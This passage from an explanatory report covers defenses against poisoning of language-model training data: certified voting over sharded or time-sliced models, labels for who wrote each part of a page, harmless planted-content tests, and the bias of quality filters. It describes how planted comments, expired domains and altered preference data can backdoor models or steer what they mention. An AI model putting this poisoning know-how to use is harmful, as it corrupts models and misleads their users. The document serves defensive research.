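Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an AI agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different valid tool. The combined models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although a developer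 with enough processors could run the models in parallel.

The guarantee covers only the 50,000 fine-tuning examples. All 500 voting copies began as the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in that model's web training text could be present in every copy.

Voting may help even where it can't guarantee protection. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of a set of human preferences used to train chatbots, far more than a vote among 20 models could be certified to withstand. They aimed to make the models mention a chosen person, company or topic. In the case where a single model did worst, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. A developer could use this approach on small, valuable datasets, such as fine-tuning records from outside suppliers, without applying it to the whole web.

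### Recording who could write each part

Besides separating comments from articles, a developer could label each part of a page by who can write it. A page might have an article that only the site's owner can edit, comments from registered users and a guestbook open to anyone. Later filters could then apply a stricter standard to the guestbook without penalising the article.

Graf and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a cruder version that gives less weight to pages where visitors can post without an account, or flags them for further checks. This would be easier to build than comment-aware extraction because it needs only one label per page. But a good article would get less weight because its page has an open comment form, even if nobody had used it.

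Labels would also have to account for changes in who controls a page. Developers can infer who was supposed to be able to write each part, but not who actually wrote it. An "owner" label is of little use if the domain has been sold, and a hacked site may contain text that its owner never approved.

### Comparing snapshots and waiting

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. They didn't test this either. Like the delays proposed earlier, this approach relies on moderators, so a comment planted on an abandoned blog would appear in every later copy and start to look well established.

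Some pipelines, including the one in *Olmo 3*, keep the newest copy of a page rather than waiting. That copy has the latest corrections but also any text that nobody has had time to remove. A developer could instead use the newest copy for the article and include only comments that also appear in an older one.

The timing of data collection can also support a formal guarantee against poisoning. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, observe that attackers can publish any number of documents but usually can't choose when a collector first sees them. In their method, the developer trains a new model for each period and combines the predictions of the most recent models by vote.

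Suppose 25 models vote, each trained on a different month of data. An attack that began three months ago can affect only three of them, even if it planted a million documents. If at least 13 of the other 22 agree on an answer, the attacker can't outvote them. If each model instead learns from several months of data, one month of planted text affects several models:

models affected = months the attack lasted + months of data per model − 1

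With two months of data per model, a three-month attack could affect four models.

Wang and Feizi built their test from 191,939 news headlines published between 2012 and 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. They didn't test language models, and training a full language model every month would be very expensive. The method also protects less against long attacks, since one lasting two years would affect nearly all the monthly models in the example.

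A developer could use the same dates more simply, by holding new text back until it has been online for some time. The date should come from the crawler's first capture, because a site's owner can print any date on a page. It should be the date of the text, not just of the domain, because an attacker can buy an old domain.

A similar rule could apply to sites whose scores suddenly improve. Link rankings usually change slowly, so a large jump is a warning sign of manipulation. But an honest site can also jump after a news event. The developer could keep using the site's old score until the new links had lasted through several crawls. The number of honest sites this would delay is unknown, since Ostendorff measured the stability of the whole ranking and didn't study sudden jumps.

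Waiting costs an attacker little, since keeping 50 domains for an extra year at $10 each adds $500. The delay does give moderators, fact-checkers and the developer's own staff more time to notice the attack, but a model trained with such a delay would know less about recent events.

### Planting harmless test pages

The best way to learn whether these measures work is to attack a private copy of the pipeline. Graf and colleagues did part of this for comments. Besides altering stored pages, they set up WordPress on their own computers, posted test comments there and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted text. A fuller test would have five steps:

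1. Write harmless content that staff can recognise later, such as a false but trivial claim about an invented village.
2. Add it to a private copy of the crawl in the places a real attacker could reach, including new sites, expired domains and comments.
3. Run the whole pipeline and count how much of the content survives each stage.
4. Count how many ordinary pages each defence removes.
5. Let a second team see the results, revise the content and try again.

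Staff would have to keep the test copy out of the real training set and search for the invented village afterwards. The marker should be in ordinary words, because a filter might reject a strange string, or rewriting might remove it, when a normal sentence would survive.

The second team matters because a defence that stops the first version of an attack may fail against later versions. Repeated revision did little to make Graf and colleagues' planted comments more effective, but it might help more with pages that an attacker writes in full.

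The test also needs enough planted pages. If none of 1,000 survive, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who planted 100,000 pages at that rate would get 300 into the training set, more than the gibberish backdoor needed. The number of test pages required is roughly

test pages = 3 × pages the attacker can plant ÷ survivors the developer can tolerate

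To rule out 250 survivors from 100,000 attempts, the developer would need to test about 1,200 pages and have none survive. To rule out 250 survivors from a million attempts, it would need to test about 12,000. Either test would add little work for software that already processes billions of pages.

### Open and secret filters

Publishing a filter lets an attacker run the same tests, although Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this advantage is still unknown.

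Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't find faults in a filter they can't examine. Ostendorff discovered that DCLM's classifier favors non-English sites only because DCLM had released the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild GPT-3's filter from a written description, so their copy may differ from the original. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers describe their filters too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them exactly.

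Secrecy also gives only partial protection, since text written to pass one selector often passes others. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the filters and keep some random choices secret. For example, a developer could release five classifiers and choose two at random for each page. An attacker would have to satisfy all five to be sure of passing, while researchers could still study each one. The developer would have to use the same two classifiers for every copy of a text, or an attacker could publish it at many addresses until one copy was assigned an easy pair.

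Developers could also publish the results of planting tests. Survival rates for planted text would let outsiders judge whether a developer had made progress, without revealing exactly which text survived. The reports on open pipelines describe filters for quality, language and duplication, but Graf and colleagues note that such quality filters aren't designed to detect planted text. The *TildeOpen LLM* report does disclose a measure against manipulation, the removal of the Pravda network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, argues that securing web-scale datasets will have to become a priority.

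### Whose writing filters remove

Every added check removes some honest writing, and some groups of writers lose more than others. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

Most of the individual effects were small. With other factors equal, a doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point increase in the average score. Schools in entirely rural counties scored about seven points lower than those in entirely urban ones. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But a small difference in average scores can matter when a strict threshold keeps only the top few percent of pages.

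The filter's scores also depended on style and subject. Opinion articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower. Those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. The filter therefore penalised some honest students without keeping out unreliable news.

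Lucy and colleagues studied a wider range of authors. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to identify the owners' jobs, interests and locations, and ran ten filters on a sample page from each site. One filter, a program that detects English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names, which the language detectors misread.

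Personal websites did better than the researchers expected. One common set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, and the other filters generally favoured individuals too. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many were product listings.

Neither study measured dialects directly. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that filters based on lists of banned words disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups.

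Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers use several in a row, which can widen the gaps. Independent filters make a stronger defense against attackers, but they also make small disadvantages accumulate. If each of three independent filters keeps 90% of the pages from one group and 80% from another, the first group ends up with 73% of its pages and the second with 51%.

Stricter reputation rules would probably make some of these exclusions worse. Expert ratings cover only about ten thousand news sites, so requiring a good rating would exclude nearly every school newspaper and personal blog. A rule based on links could reverse the advantage individuals have with text filters, because a personal site usually attracts fewer links than a company's. Reputation could still help when a text filter can't tell accurate news from inaccurate news, at least for the small number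 of sites with very bad records.

The other measures would affect small publishers differently. A delay would hurt a new site for only a few months, while a minimum link score might exclude it permanently. A cap per domain would increase small sites' share of the data by reducing that of the largest sites, but bloggers who share a domain such as blogspot.com would have to split one allowance.

A developer could measure many of these effects before adopting a rule. Lucy and colleagues have released their dataset, so the developer could apply a proposed link or reputation threshold to its 10.3 million websites and count the excluded sites by region, occupation and type of owner. The dataset's crawls end in mid-2023, so testing how delays affect new sites would require more recent data.
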